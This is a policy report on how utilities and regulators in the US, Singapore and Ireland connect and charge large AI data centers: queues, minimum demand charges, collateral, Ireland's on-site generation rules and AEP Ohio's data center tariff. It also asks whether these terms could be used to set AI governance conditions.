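# Grid connection and electricity tariff terms as leverage over AI data centers

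## How large electricity users are connected and charged

AI data centers house the specialized computers that train and run artificial intelligence systems, and the largest use as much electricity as a city. To get that power from the public grid, their owners need a connection and a contract. Over the past few years, utilities, governments and grid operators have begun to set terms for large data centers that ordinary businesses never face, such as minimum payments, cash collateral, a promise to cut demand in emergencies, and disclosure of applications filed elsewhere. Some people now propose also using such terms to influence how companies build and secure AI. Whether that could work depends a good deal on how the electricity system connects and charges its biggest customers.

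### Power, energy and the grid

A megawatt (MW) measures how fast a customer draws electricity, and a megawatt-hour (MWh) is the amount consumed by drawing one megawatt for one hour. *Speed to Power* (Kahrl and Frick, 2026), a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory report, uses the example of a data center with a peak demand of 500 MW. It would consume about 4.4 million MWh a year at full power, or 3.5 million if it averaged 80% of its peak (a "load factor" of 0.8). A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW, which Fortune (2026) estimates can power 750,000 American homes.

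Fuel costs depend on how many megawatt-hours a customer uses. But the wires, transformers and power plants have to be large enough for the most megawatts the customer might draw at once, and they cost the same whether the customer uses them or not.

Power plants generate electricity, high-voltage transmission lines carry it over long distances, and lower-voltage distribution lines take it to homes and shops. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that the biggest data centers connect straight to transmission lines, so they make little or no use of the distribution network. In much of the United States, one utility owns the power plants and both kinds of lines. Thirteen states have full retail competition, in which customers choose their energy supplier. In many regions, a separate grid operator runs the transmission system and the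 power market. PJM does this in the mid-Atlantic and part of the Midwest, and ERCOT does it in most of Texas.

### From application to live supply

Special connection rules apply only to electricity users above a certain size. *Comparative Analysis of Large Load Interconnection Requirements Across U.S. Transmission Entities* (Zahedi, Anilkumar and Zamani, 2026) reports thresholds between 10 MW and 75 MW, most often 50 MW, across eleven utilities and grid operators. A user above the threshold is called a large load, and its interconnection is the studies, agreements and construction needed to connect it to the grid.

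Only a minority of utilities have a complete written procedure for connecting large loads. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026) distills seven phases from the procedures of those that do. The developer first asks the utility about possible sites and dates. It then files an application, with a deposit, stating where it wants to connect, how much power it needs and how fast its demand will grow. The utility makes a quick check for obvious obstacles, such as the lack of a suitable line nearby. In the system impact study, engineers then simulate the grid with the new load attached, look for overloaded lines, voltage problems and instability, and work out which upgrades would fix them. A facilities study turns the upgrades into engineering designs. The two sides sign an interconnection agreement covering costs, schedule and operating duties. Finally, they build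 and test the connection and energize it, meaning that power flows for the first time. Nearly every utility requires that it approve the customer's protection equipment (the relays and breakers that isolate a fault) before energizing the connection, according to *Best Practices for Large Load Interconnections* (Zahedi, Zamani and Anilkumar, 2025).

Which phase takes longest varies. Kahrl and Frick say in one passage that it is construction and in another that it is the studies. In their one detailed timeline, construction takes longer. American Transmission Company, which owns high-voltage lines in the upper Midwest, expects planning and studies to take 6 to 18 months and any line extension to take 18 to 60 months.

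Applicants wait in an interconnection queue, and its length is a poor guide to how much will be built. Developers often cannot tell what a connection will cost or when they will get it, so some file several applications for a single facility. Thomas and Matevosyan note that utility staff then have to process every one. In March 2026, ERCOT's queue held more than 410 GW of requests, and nearly 88% of the projects were data centers.

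At the end of the process, the customer normally gets firm service, which means the utility has checked that it can meet the customer's expected demand in every hour of the year and has built any upgrades needed to do so. A developer that wants to connect sooner may accept non-firm service, which allows the grid operator to interrupt supply under stated conditions. Sometimes this arrangement lasts only until the upgrades are finished.

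### How a utility recovers its costs

A regulated utility charges according to a tariff, a published schedule of prices and contract terms that the state's utility commission has to approve. The commission begins with the total that the utility may collect in a year, its revenue requirement. Xie and colleagues set out the standard formula, which in words is:

revenue requirement = operating expenses + depreciation + (rate of return × rate base) + taxes

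The rate base is the money that the utility has invested in equipment and not yet written off. Customers pay for a new $200 million substation over decades, through yearly depreciation charges plus a return on the part not yet written off. The utility makes its profit from that return, so it has a reason to build.

The utility then divides the total among classes of customer, such as households, small businesses and large industry. Kahrl and Frick describe three steps in this process, called cost allocation. The utility first sorts its costs by function (generation, transmission, distribution, administration). It then sorts them by whether they rise with peak demand, energy consumed or the number of customers. Finally, it assigns each class a share. It usually divides transmission costs according to each class's share of peak demand, so a class that accounts for half of peak demand pays half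 of the cost.

An example from Kahrl and Frick shows how a new data center can change what other customers pay. A utility has a peak of 5,000 MW and transmission costs of $300 million a year, or $5.00 per kilowatt per month. A 500 MW data center then requires upgrades costing another $20 million a year. Spreading the new total of $320 million over 5,500 MW lowers the charge to $4.85, so every existing customer pays less. If the upgrades cost $30 million a year, the charge would stay at $5.00. Above that amount, other customers would pay more, even if the data center paid its full share on time. Much of the argument over household bills is about whether a given project's upgrade costs exceed this break-even point. Xie and colleagues think the risk of exceeding it has grown, because new equipment now costs far more than the older equipment already in the rate base.

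The way a commission measures peak demand also affects how much each customer pays. If it counts only a few hours of the year, a customer that can predict those hours and cut its use then avoids part of the cost. Texas regulators are reconsidering a method based on four peak hours a year for this reason. Kahrl and Frick raise a related problem. Customers that run at full load around the clock can create a need for expensive new power plants that run all year, and a formula based on a few peak hours may charge them too little for those plants.

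### When the customer uses less than it reserved

If a data center uses less power than it requested, never arrives, or leaves early, the utility is left with equipment that nobody is paying for in full. The unrecovered part of the equipment's cost is called a stranded cost.

Suppose a utility spends $200 million on lines and transformers for a data center that has reserved 500 MW, its contract capacity. Depreciation, return and taxes on the equipment come to $24 million a year. The utility sets a demand charge of $4 per kilowatt per month, which recovers exactly that sum if the data center uses all 500 MW, but it uses only 200 MW, or 40%. The last column shows a minimum demand charge, under which the customer pays for at least 80% of its contract capacity even if it uses less. All of these figures, including the 80% minimum, are illustrative.

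| Per year (illustrative) | No minimum | Minimum of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity billed | 200 MW | 400 MW |
| Data center pays | $9.6 million | $19.2 million |
| Left for others to pay | $14.4 million | $4.8 million |

"Others" usually means the utility's remaining customers, whose rates go up at the next review. Spread evenly over a million customers, $14.4 million is $14.40 a year each. The commission can also refuse to let the utility recover the money, in which case the shareholders bear the loss. Or a new customer may take the spare capacity.

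The 80% figure is realistic. Kahrl and Frick found that just over half of the 66 large-load tariffs in an industry database had a minimum of this kind, typically 75% to 90% of either contract capacity or demand in an earlier period.

A minimum demand charge can still leave some costs unrecovered. It lasts only as long as the contract, usually 10 to 15 years under recent tariffs, while the utility may take 40 years to write off the equipment. If the customer in the example left after 12 years, and the utility was writing off the $200 million evenly over 40, $140 million would still be outstanding. Many tariffs add an exit fee in case the customer leaves before the contract ends, and most require collateral in case it goes bankrupt. The utility also usually agrees to a load ramp, a schedule on which the minimum rises to its full level over several years. Other customers pay the shortfall during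 the ramp unless the utility's costs rise on the same schedule.

Small errors in price or forecast can determine who loses money. In another of Kahrl and Frick's examples, a utility builds a 600 MW power plant for a data center that then grows more slowly than planned and later becomes more efficient. At a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, the utility has a shortfall of about $20 million in present value over twenty years, whereas at 6.1 cents it would have had a surplus.

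### Who sets the terms

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales, while the states regulate retail sales, local distribution and power plants. FERC restates this legal division in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). A data center normally buys power at retail, under state rules, but the power arrives over transmission lines whose rates FERC oversees. The exact boundary between federal and state authority over large loads is in dispute, and FERC issued a set of orders about it in June 2026.

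The duty to serve is one of two older principles that limit what a utility can demand. A regulated utility generally has a monopoly in its territory, and in exchange it must supply any customer there who accepts the approved terms. The duty sets no deadline for connection, however. Utilities generally do not connect customers they cannot supply reliably, so in practice they delay developers far more often than they refuse them.

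The other principle is the ban on undue discrimination. Federal law applies it to transmission and wholesale rates, and states have their own versions for retail service. A utility may still treat two customers differently if a relevant difference between them, such as the cost or risk of serving them, justifies it. Ohio's commission accepted a tariff written only for data centers because the utility had produced evidence of a reasonable basis for singling them out.

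Together these principles make it hard for a utility to impose its own demands on one developer and not another. Large customers have often negotiated individual contracts, but the trend is toward standard published terms. Anyone who wants to attach a new condition to power supply will generally have to get it into those terms by persuading a commission, a legislature or FERC.

### Waiting time and leverage

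Leverage here means the ability to get a developer to accept a condition because refusing it would be worse than accepting it, mainly due to delay.

The average wait for a grid connection in the main US data center markets now exceeds four years, and in Northern Virginia, the largest market in the world, it is seven. Spencer Ogden's *Why Are Data Centers Waiting Years for a Grid Connection?* reports these figures from the property firm JLL's 2026 outlook and puts data center construction time at 18 to 24 months. Waits differ greatly between sites, but Xie and colleagues describe the same mismatch, with data centers taking 12 to 24 months and new power plants and transmission lines taking three to seven years. Large transformers alone take two to four years to arrive, according to Electrical Contractor's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center*.

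A finished data center without power is expensive for an AI developer, because its chips lose value as better ones come out and competitors with power keep training and selling. Fortune reports that companies typically ask utilities for power within two years. Some will pay to get it sooner, and Pacific Gas and Electric in California offers faster connection to customers who fund the transmission work up front.

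This leverage is limited because a developer with a second site can abandon the first, and one with its own generators needs less from the grid. For example, the campus that Crusoe, a data center company, is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will need 1.2 GW and has permits for about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines.

The conditions a developer might have to accept fall into two groups. Grid-related conditions concern the costs, reliability or planning of the electricity system. They include minimum demand charges, collateral and technical rules, such as Southern Company's rule that a large load may not change its demand by more than 20 MW per minute. AI governance conditions concern how a company develops, secures, tests or uses its AI systems. An example would be a rule that a data center may have power only if its operator protects its models against theft, or lets outsiders test them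 for dangerous abilities.

Some grid-related conditions affect the computing itself. The power that AI training draws rises and falls with each step of the calculation, so a limit on swings in demand may oblige an operator to change how it runs a training job. Such a limit is still grid-related, because its purpose is to keep the grid stable. All seven categories of requirement that Zahedi and colleagues compared are grid-related. None of the eleven organizations asks about AI directly. American Electric Power and Southern Company come closest by asking in their applications what the facility is for, as part of the data they collect for modeling how the load will behave.

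## Singapore and Ireland ration power to data centers, 2019–2026

Singapore and Ireland both ran short of capacity for data centers before the current AI boom. Singapore paused new ones in 2019, and Ireland's grid operator stopped offering new connections around Dublin at the end of 2021. When they began taking applications again, Singapore asked developers for efficient buildings and investment in its economy, and Ireland asked for new power plants, in addition to payment for grid connections.

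### Singapore's pause and the pilot call

The Economic Development Board (EDB), Singapore's government agency for attracting foreign investment, says the government told the industry in 2019 that it was temporarily pausing the growth of data centers while it reviewed their use of land, water and energy. Companies could still build facilities that the government had already authorized, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore selects Equinix, Microsoft, AirTrunk, and GDS for 80MW data center trial*.

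After the pause, EDB and the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which oversees the digital sector, invited companies on July 20, 2022 to compete for new capacity. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022) lists the requirements, some of which were fixed minimums. A winner had to earn the top rating under Green Mark, a Singaporean efficiency certificate, and reach a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.3 or lower at full load. PUE is a facility's annual electricity use divided by that of its computing equipment, so at 1.3, cooling and other overheads add 30% to the computers' own consumption.

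Other requirements were open-ended. Bidders had to propose how they would use renewable energy and strengthen Singapore as a technology hub. They also had to state how much they would spend and what other business they would bring, such as research and development.

The agencies received more than 20 proposals. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot data centre* (2023) names four winners for about 80 MW: Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance. The agencies later finalized all four awards, according to IMDA's *Call for Application*. Together, the four winners received less than a sixth of the power that one 500 MW data center would need.

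### What a competition lets a government ask for

Unlike an American utility, which has a duty to serve, Singapore's agencies could choose among applicants. They set a minimum and compared how far each bidder would go beyond it. More than four in five proposals were going to lose, so a company that offered only the minimum had good reason to expect to lose. The agencies did not need to know in advance how much a developer could promise, because they could learn this from the bids.

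The criteria could also include commitments unrelated to electricity. EDB credited the pilot's winners with planning more submarine cable capacity and making "significant economic commitments" outside the data centers. Applicants did not have to show that a research partnership made the grid more reliable.

Singapore's agencies judged proposals "holistically" and published their criteria without weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much efficiency a bidder could trade for investment. An investment agency and a digital regulator ran the competition, and the prize was permission to build. A utility commission bound by a rule against undue discrimination would find it much harder to allocate grid connections this way.

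The second call opened in December 2025, more than two years after the agencies said in 2023 that they aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months. EDB's *Launch of second data centre* (2025) sets out stricter minimums, and EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of second data centre* (2026) gives the results.

| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | July 20, 2022 | December 1, 2025 |
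| Winners announced | July 14, 2023 | August 21, 2026 |
| Capacity awarded | About 80 MW | 200 MW |
| Proposals | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Winners | 4 | 4 |
| Required PUE | 1.3 or better | 1.25 or better |
| Green energy | Bidder's own proposal | At least 50% from eligible sources |

Every bidder now had to supply green energy, which had previously been optional. Eligible sources include biomethane, low-carbon hydrogen and ammonia, and solar panels built into a facility's walls. The four winners, Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel Data Centres and ST Telemedia Global Data Centres, provisionally received 50 MW each. All four will build on Jurong Island, where a state agency is developing a low-carbon data center park.

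According to EDB, the winners committed to exceed the minimum sustainability requirements, but it is unclear by how much. The fact sheet gives their share of green energy as "more than 50%" in one paragraph and "at least 50%" in another, and the minimum was 50%. The evidence from Singapore is mostly about what companies will promise, since neither announcement of winners sets out a penalty for missing a target and the second reports no measured efficiency from the pilot's sites.

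Companies can also avoid the competition through the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme, which takes proposals with "transformative and outsized" benefits for Singapore.

### Ireland's 2021 direction and the Dublin freeze

Ireland was short of grid capacity. Peak demand on the whole island is about 7.5 GW, according to the *Data Centre Constrained Area Overview* (2026) from EirGrid, the grid operator. EirGrid has contracts with 2 GW of data centers, mostly around Dublin, where high-voltage lines built in the 1970s and 1980s had left spare capacity. The energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), puts data centers' share of national electricity demand at 5% in 2015 and 22% in 2024. EirGrid documents reported by the broadcaster RTÉ describe a new substation in west Dublin whose capacity was "exhausted by data centres before it was completed".

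The CRU consulted on limits in June 2021. It rejected a formal moratorium as contrary to government policy, according to the law firm Philip Lee's history of the rules. Doing nothing would have led to shortages, so it chose a third option, which it called "the most equitable solution", as reported in Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*.

On November 23, 2021, the CRU issued a direction to EirGrid and to ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage lines, according to an official statement to the Oireachtas, Ireland's parliament (2024). The two companies had to consider whether an applicant's site was in a constrained part of the network, whether the applicant could generate its own power, and whether it could cut demand on request. They could offer a connection only if doing so was consistent with the system's needs.

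Within weeks EirGrid was telling data center operators that it would not connect new facilities in the Dublin area until at least 2028. RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium* attributes the operators' shock to a difference in how they and EirGrid interpreted the direction. Operators thought they could keep growing if they supplied their own generation, and EirGrid's chief executive had said much the same in public on December 1, but EirGrid then treated location as decisive. The regulator had rejected a moratorium, but the law firm William Fry, in *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, calls the result a de facto one.

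Operators complained that the decision came without warning and that the authorities had failed to prepare for constraints they had long predicted. The head of IDA Ireland, the state agency for foreign investment, raised concerns with EirGrid and afterward believed that it would consider Dublin applications case by case. EirGrid soon repeated that it would not. The CRU defended its direction, saying it allowed the sector to grow while protecting the electricity supply.

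Some in the industry had also feared for connections that EirGrid had already agreed, totaling about 1,800 MW according to The Irish Times' *Future of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. EirGrid did not change those agreements, which protected the companies that held them but meant the freeze could do little about demand already under contract. EirGrid forecasts that contracted projects alone will raise data centers' share of national demand to 31% by 2034.

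### A power plant for every data center

The CRU replaced the 2021 direction on December 12, 2025. Its new policy mostly follows a February 2025 draft, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026), and makes generation compulsory. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) sets out the details for new applications to join the high-voltage network.

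A data center of about 10 MW or more must provide enough new generation or storage to cover its full contract capacity, either on its site or on the same local network. EirGrid discounts the plant's rated output to allow for breakdowns and other limits, so a 30 MW data center needs about 34.8 MW of plant before any credit for renewables. The plant has its own connection and meter and sells into the wholesale market like any other power station. The data center may not draw power until the plant is running. In return, the data center is exempt from mandatory demand cuts.

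The second condition is that new renewable projects in the Republic of Ireland must supply at least 80% of the data center's annual demand. The projects cannot rely on state support schemes, and the data center has six years from connection to comply. EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a data center that draws 100 MW all year, which adds up to 876 GWh. A 100 MW solar farm running at an average of 20% of its capacity produces 175 GWh a year, so four of them would just meet the target. But the grid operator sometimes has to reduce solar farms' output because the grid cannot use or carry all of it. If this cuts production by 7%, the four farms cover only 74% of the data center's demand, and the developer needs another 30 MW of solar or a data center of less than 92 MW.

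Ireland's written rules require a data center's owner to report every year. If the data center misses the 80% requirement in the seventh year, EirGrid may cut its contract capacity to the level it has met or end the connection agreement. If its power plant fails or withdraws, the data center needs a credible plan for an immediate replacement or faces similar penalties.

The renewable penalty will go untested for a long time. EirGrid considers greater Dublin "fully constrained", so new data centers cannot connect there. One reason is that each applicant must bring a power plant. Nearby generators add to the surge of current in a short circuit, and Dublin's circuit breakers have little margin left to interrupt it. EirGrid roughly estimates that Galway, Limerick and Cork could each take 50 to 100 MW, but probably not before the mid-2030s. A data center connected in 2035 would face its first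 renewable assessment for the year beginning in 2041.

The industry received the new policy more warmly than the freeze. RTÉ reported that the American Chamber of Commerce Ireland welcomed its "much-needed clarity". Developers' lawyers have since objected to details of EirGrid's version. For example, Mason Hayes & Curran's *New data centre connection rules* complains that a renewable project without a buyer might be denied the status of new merely because it got its grid connection through an earlier process.

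### What the Irish regulator thought it could require

The CRU also considered setting conditions on emissions, but found nothing in its governing statute or Ireland's climate law that let it expressly require data centers to reduce or offset them. The statute did oblige it to take account of renewable energy policy when setting connection rules, so it required renewable electricity instead. Lynn Boylan, a member of the European Parliament for Dublin and a critic of the policy, quotes the relevant passages in *Supreme Court ruling leaves CRU data centre policy legally untenable*.

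Boylan argues that a later Supreme Court ruling shows climate law does bind the regulator, and that the CRU could refuse data centers that do not fit within the country's carbon budgets. Three environmental groups are making a related case in court. On April 27, 2026, the High Court gave them permission to proceed, according to Friends of the Earth Ireland's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026). The groups say the policy would lock in decades of gas use. EirGrid warns developers that the rules may change and that anyone who applies in the meantime does so at their own risk.

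An energy regulator that doubts it has the power to limit emissions from electricity use is unlikely to claim power over the security or testing of AI models, and would almost certainly want a new law first.

### Where the investment went

Evidence of relocation is limited. JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call* reports that Singapore's scarce land, planning controls and environmental rules led global technology companies to consider alternatives such as Johor, the neighboring Malaysian state, but it gives no figures for how much they built there. It also puts Singapore's construction costs at $14.53 per watt in 2025, second only to Tokyo, so some companies would have looked elsewhere even without the pause.

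The Singaporean government seems to have expected much of the computing to be done abroad. EDB listed links between the pilot winners' Singapore sites and "offshore DCs" among the winners' strengths. A strict condition in Singapore can therefore affect the part of a company's business that has to be there but not the rest.

In early 2022, RTÉ found that industry and government in Ireland were worried about losing investment, but it found no sign that operators were ready to leave. Many wanted to stay near their existing Dublin sites, because even a few milliseconds of delay between facilities can matter to them. A more recent EirGrid survey found interest in another 6 GW of data centers, at least twenty times what EirGrid thinks the three western sites could take. But expressing interest doesn't commit a company to build, so the survey provides little evidence of how many projects Ireland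 has lost.

### Conditions on the computing itself

Singapore did consider what the computers would be used for. EDB counted the pilot winners' plans to bring AI computing to the country in their favor, and bidders in the second call were asked how they would strengthen Singapore as a "trusted hub" for AI. Both calls also required bidders to work with the users of their equipment so that less of it sat idle. None of the published criteria covers how a company protects its models from theft or tests them for dangerous abilities.

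EirGrid mentions AI only because swings in an AI data center's demand could destabilize the grid, and none of its requirements concerns what the operator trains. Applicants must submit a profile of their expected demand, including any fluctuations, and EirGrid will end an application if it finds that the facility would make the grid unstable.

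## AEP Ohio's connection freeze and data center tariff, 2023–2026

In March 2023, AEP Ohio stopped signing service agreements with data centers in central Ohio. The company is a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP) and delivers electricity to about 1.5 million customers. Like EirGrid in Dublin, it was running out of capacity on its high-voltage lines. The freeze lasted about 28 months, until Ohio's regulator approved a tariff that charges large data centers for most of the power they reserve, whether or not they use it.

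### Why AEP Ohio stopped

Data centers in central Ohio drew about 100 MW in 2020 and 600 MW in 2024, according to company testimony reported in Power Magazine's *Regulator Approves AEP Ohio's Landmark Data Center Tariff*. AEP Ohio had also signed agreements that would add 4,400 MW of demand by 2030, including 4,000 MW from data centers. This would more than double the region's peak of about 4,000 MW. The figures for the agreements and the peak come from the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) final order in the case, which Walmart (2025) filed in a Florida rate case.

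Central Ohio had no power plants under PJM's control, so it imported its electricity over 765-kilovolt lines. AEP's planners calculated that adding 1,500 MW to a load of 10,000 MW would overload equipment and cause voltage problems across the region. Adding 4,500 MW would require three new 765-kilovolt lines. Sidecat, a Meta company, complained that AEP Ohio had produced only a one-page summary of these studies.

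During the freeze, data center developers could join a first-come, first-served queue without signing anything. By May 2024, the queue held more than 50 customers with about 90 sites. Together they wanted over 30,000 MW, more than three times AEP Ohio's 2023 peak demand of 9,388 MW.

*Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a critique by the think tank The Buckeye Institute, points out that AEP Ohio imposed the freeze without PUCO's prior approval. Google objected that AEP Ohio waited more than a year before telling the commission in a public filing. Google, Sidecat and others also argued that the freeze violated the duty to serve, because Ohio law requires a utility to provide "physically adequate" service. AEP Ohio replied that the duty covers only reasonable requests, and that connecting everyone would have risked blackouts for existing customers.

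The commission accepted this and imposed no penalty, but it told AEP Ohio to end the freeze once the new tariff took effect. So a utility with a duty to serve was able to refuse new contracts to one industry for more than two years.

The Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, said the freeze had also weakened its members' bargaining position in the negotiations. AEP Ohio had said it would keep the freeze in place while its tariff application was pending, so contesting the terms meant waiting longer for a contract.

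### Two rival settlements

AEP Ohio applied for the new terms on May 13, 2024. It asked for a minimum demand charge starting at 90% of contract capacity, an exit fee, collateral, and a requirement to take part in emergency demand cuts. It also proposed a separate tariff for "mobile" data centers of 1 MW or more, such as cryptocurrency mines in movable containers.

In Ohio, the parties to such a case can negotiate a settlement and ask the commission to adopt it. After AEP Ohio held seven meetings open to all parties, two groups filed competing settlements. PUCO (2025) lists the backers of each. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Sidecat and the Data Center Coalition filed theirs on October 10, along with several power suppliers, the Ohio Blockchain Council and the energy group of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association. AEP Ohio filed the other on October 23, joined by the commission's staff, the Ohio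 Consumers' Counsel (the state's advocate for households), the Ohio Energy Group, Walmart and Ohio Partners for Affordable Energy.

| | Data center companies' settlement (rejected) | AEP Ohio's settlement (adopted) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Any new customer above 50 MW, if AEP Ohio proves a transmission constraint at the site | Data centers above 25 MW |
| Ramp, years 1 to 4 | At least 30%, 50%, 70%, 90% of contract capacity | At least 50%, 65%, 80%, 90% |
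| Contract length after the ramp | 8, 10 or 12 years | 8 years |
| Highest minimum demand charge | 85%, 80% or 75% of contract capacity, falling with contract length | 85% |
| Early exit | After year 5 with a one-year fee, or after year 7 or 9 with no fee, depending on contract length | Five years after the ramp, for three years' minimum charges |
| Collateral | Only from 75 MW, with exemptions for a good credit rating or ample cash | Required below a set credit rating |
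| Capacity a customer can pass to another | Up to 50% | Up to 25% |

The coalition conceded that the difference in terms was "a matter of degree, and not a categorical difference". Its members had already offered to accept minimum charges, a load ramp and, for the largest customers, collateral. The remaining dispute was over how strict the terms should be and whether they should apply only to data centers.

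The two sides also disagreed about how much money AEP Ohio needed to secure. A witness for the coalition estimated that 6,407 MW of new data centers, paying for at least 60% of their capacity for eight years, would bring in $2.1 billion in present value. A new high-voltage line would cost $1.2 billion over 40 years, so he concluded that even a 60% minimum was ample. AEP Ohio replied that he had assumed only one line. If three were needed at the same cost each, they would total $3.6 billion. On his assumptions, even an 85% minimum would bring in only about $3 billion, although customers that used more than the minimum would pay more.

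PUCO's five commissioners unanimously adopted AEP Ohio's settlement on July 9, 2025. They thought the companies' version would let data centers reserve far more power than they needed at too little cost. According to Utility Dive, the commissioners' only change to AEP Ohio's settlement was to let a customer's financial sponsor provide the collateral if the sponsor also signed the contract.

### What a data center has to agree to

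The tariff applies to new data centers, including cryptocurrency mines, that need more than 25 MW, and to existing ones that expand by more than 25 MW. A developer cannot avoid it by splitting a campus into smaller facilities, because AEP Ohio counts their demand together. Data centers that had already signed agreements keep their old terms unless they expand beyond the limit.

The monthly minimum demand charge is based on either 85% of the customer's highest billed demand in the previous 11 months or a figure derived from its contract capacity, whichever is greater. The order sets the second figure on a sliding scale, although news reports usually give it as a flat 85% of contract capacity. For contract capacities between 25 and 75 MW, the figure is 15 MW plus 85% of the capacity above 25 MW. For larger customers, it is 57.5 MW plus all of the capacity above 75 MW, up to a ceiling of 85%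 of total contract capacity, which applies from about 117 MW.

| Contract capacity | Minimum billed | Share of contract capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 30 MW | 19.25 MW | 64% |
| 50 MW | 36.25 MW | 72.5% |
| 75 MW | 57.5 MW | 77% |
| 100 MW | 82.5 MW | 82.5% |
| 200 MW | 170 MW | 85% |

A new data center can take up to four years to reach its full contract capacity. One contracting for 100 MW must reserve at least 50 MW in the first year, 65 MW in the second, 80 MW in the third and 90 MW in the fourth. The order is somewhat unclear about the resulting bills. Applying the sliding scale to 50 MW would give a first-year billing minimum of 36.25 MW, but AEP Ohio described the minimum as starting at 50% of contract capacity, which would be 50 MW.

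The contract lasts eight years after the ramp, or up to 12 years in all. The customer can leave early after five of those eight years by paying an exit fee equal to three years of minimum charges.

A customer rated below A- by S&P or A3 by Moody's must also provide a guarantee from its parent company, or a letter of credit or cash worth half its minimum charges under the contract. AEP Ohio (2025) describes this as proof that data center owners are "financially viable". Vorys' *Public Utilities Commission of Ohio Authorizes Tariff*, a law firm's summary, reports that to be exempt, a customer must also have cash worth more than ten times the collateral. However, in the order's comparison, that test appears only in the rejected settlement, as an alternative to the credit rating.

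Other terms prevent customers from avoiding these payments. A data center can ask AEP Ohio to transfer up to a quarter of its contract capacity to another data center, but it may not profit from the transfer or leave other customers with a stranded cost. If it subtracts its own generation from its demand, it needs equipment that cuts its load instantly when its generators fail. A data center also cannot join AEP Ohio's programs that base transmission charges on a customer's use during one or six peaks.

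AEP Ohio listed "foreign adversary provisions" among the settlement's essential protections. These may concern something other than cost or reliability, but the order does not specify what they require.

### What a half-empty data center pays

Suppose a data center has finished its ramp, reserves 100 MW and uses only 40 MW. At an illustrative price of $10 per kilowatt per month, it would pay $400,000 a month without a minimum. Under the tariff, AEP Ohio bills it for 82.5 MW, so it pays $825,000. (A flat 85% minimum would make this $850,000.) The exit fee is 36 times the monthly minimum, or $29.7 million.

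AEP Ohio's earlier tariff also had a minimum, so the new one raises the bill by less than this suggests. Vorys puts the earlier minimum at 65%, while a forecasting document that AEP gave PJM seems to put it at 60%. If either share applied to contract capacity, the same data center would have paid $650,000 or $600,000 a month under the earlier tariff, making the increase $175,000 or $225,000.

The exit fee gives the customer no discount. The customer can leave no earlier than three years before the contract ends, and the fee equals three years of minimum charges. It would pay the same $29.7 million if it stayed until the end and used no electricity. If it left a year later, it would still owe three years of charges, though only two years of the contract would remain. The fee therefore protects AEP Ohio's income only up to the end of the contract.

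The collateral could be larger than the exit fee. Minimum charges over the eight years total $79.2 million, so a customer without the required credit rating or a parent's guarantee would have to post nearly $40 million, and more once the ramp years are included. This would burden a small developer much more than Microsoft or Google, which are exempt because of their credit ratings.

This money may not all go toward reducing other customers' bills. AEP Ohio has six months after receiving exit fees or seized collateral to propose how to return them to its customers. Municipal utilities and electric cooperatives, which help pay for AEP's transmission lines, complained that nothing guaranteed them a share. PUCO said it had no authority over the wholesale charges they pay.

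The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025) makes a different criticism, quoting AEP telling investors that contractual minimums were helping to raise its revenue. AEP therefore had a financial interest in the minimums as well as a duty to protect its other customers, though this does not show that the minimums are too high.

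### Whether a tariff can single out data centers

The main legal objection was that a tariff for one industry violated Ohio's ban on undue discrimination. The Data Center Coalition cited a 1979 Ohio Supreme Court decision that required "actual and measurable differences" between customers that a utility treats differently. AEP Ohio had presented no study showing that a data center cost more to serve than a factory with the same demand. Its sister companies in Indiana and West Virginia had also agreed to terms for all large customers, whatever their business.

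PUCO applied a more lenient test from a 1994 decision, under which a utility may treat customers differently if it has a reasonable basis for doing so. It found several reasons to treat data centers differently. They were causing nearly all of the growth that required new lines. They ran near full power day and night, so they could not reduce the strain on the grid by shifting their use to hours of lower demand. Some could relocate easily. They also shared risks that other customers did not, since a breakthrough in efficiency or a change in the market could reduce demand across the industry.

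The argument about shared risk is the strongest of these. A region's factories make different things and seldom all decline together, but many data centers could cut back at once if AI companies needed less computing. The argument about relocation applies much better to cryptocurrency machines in a container than to a permanent campus. Amazon told the commission that its cloud business had invested $10.3 billion in Ohio between 2015 and 2023. In response to the argument about moving use to quieter hours, the companies said they could cut demand at peak times. PUCO answered that AEP Ohio would still have to build enough transmission for their full capacity.

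The commission accepted the Ohio Energy Group's further point that data centers pay the same prices per kilowatt and per kilowatt-hour as other large customers. A data center that forecasts its needs accurately and uses what it reserves should therefore pay no more than it would have under the general tariff.

All of these reasons concern the cost or risk of supplying electricity. They would not justify treating a data center differently based on how its operator tests or secures its AI models.

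### Rehearing, appeal and a change in 2026

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Ohio Manufacturers' Association asked PUCO to reconsider, and it refused, according to News From The States. After the refusal in early September 2025, the manufacturers' association took the case to the Ohio Supreme Court. In *OMA Asks Ohio Supreme Court to Overturn PUCO's Discriminatory Rate Plan Decision* (2025), the association says the tariff "unfairly discriminates against large energy users".

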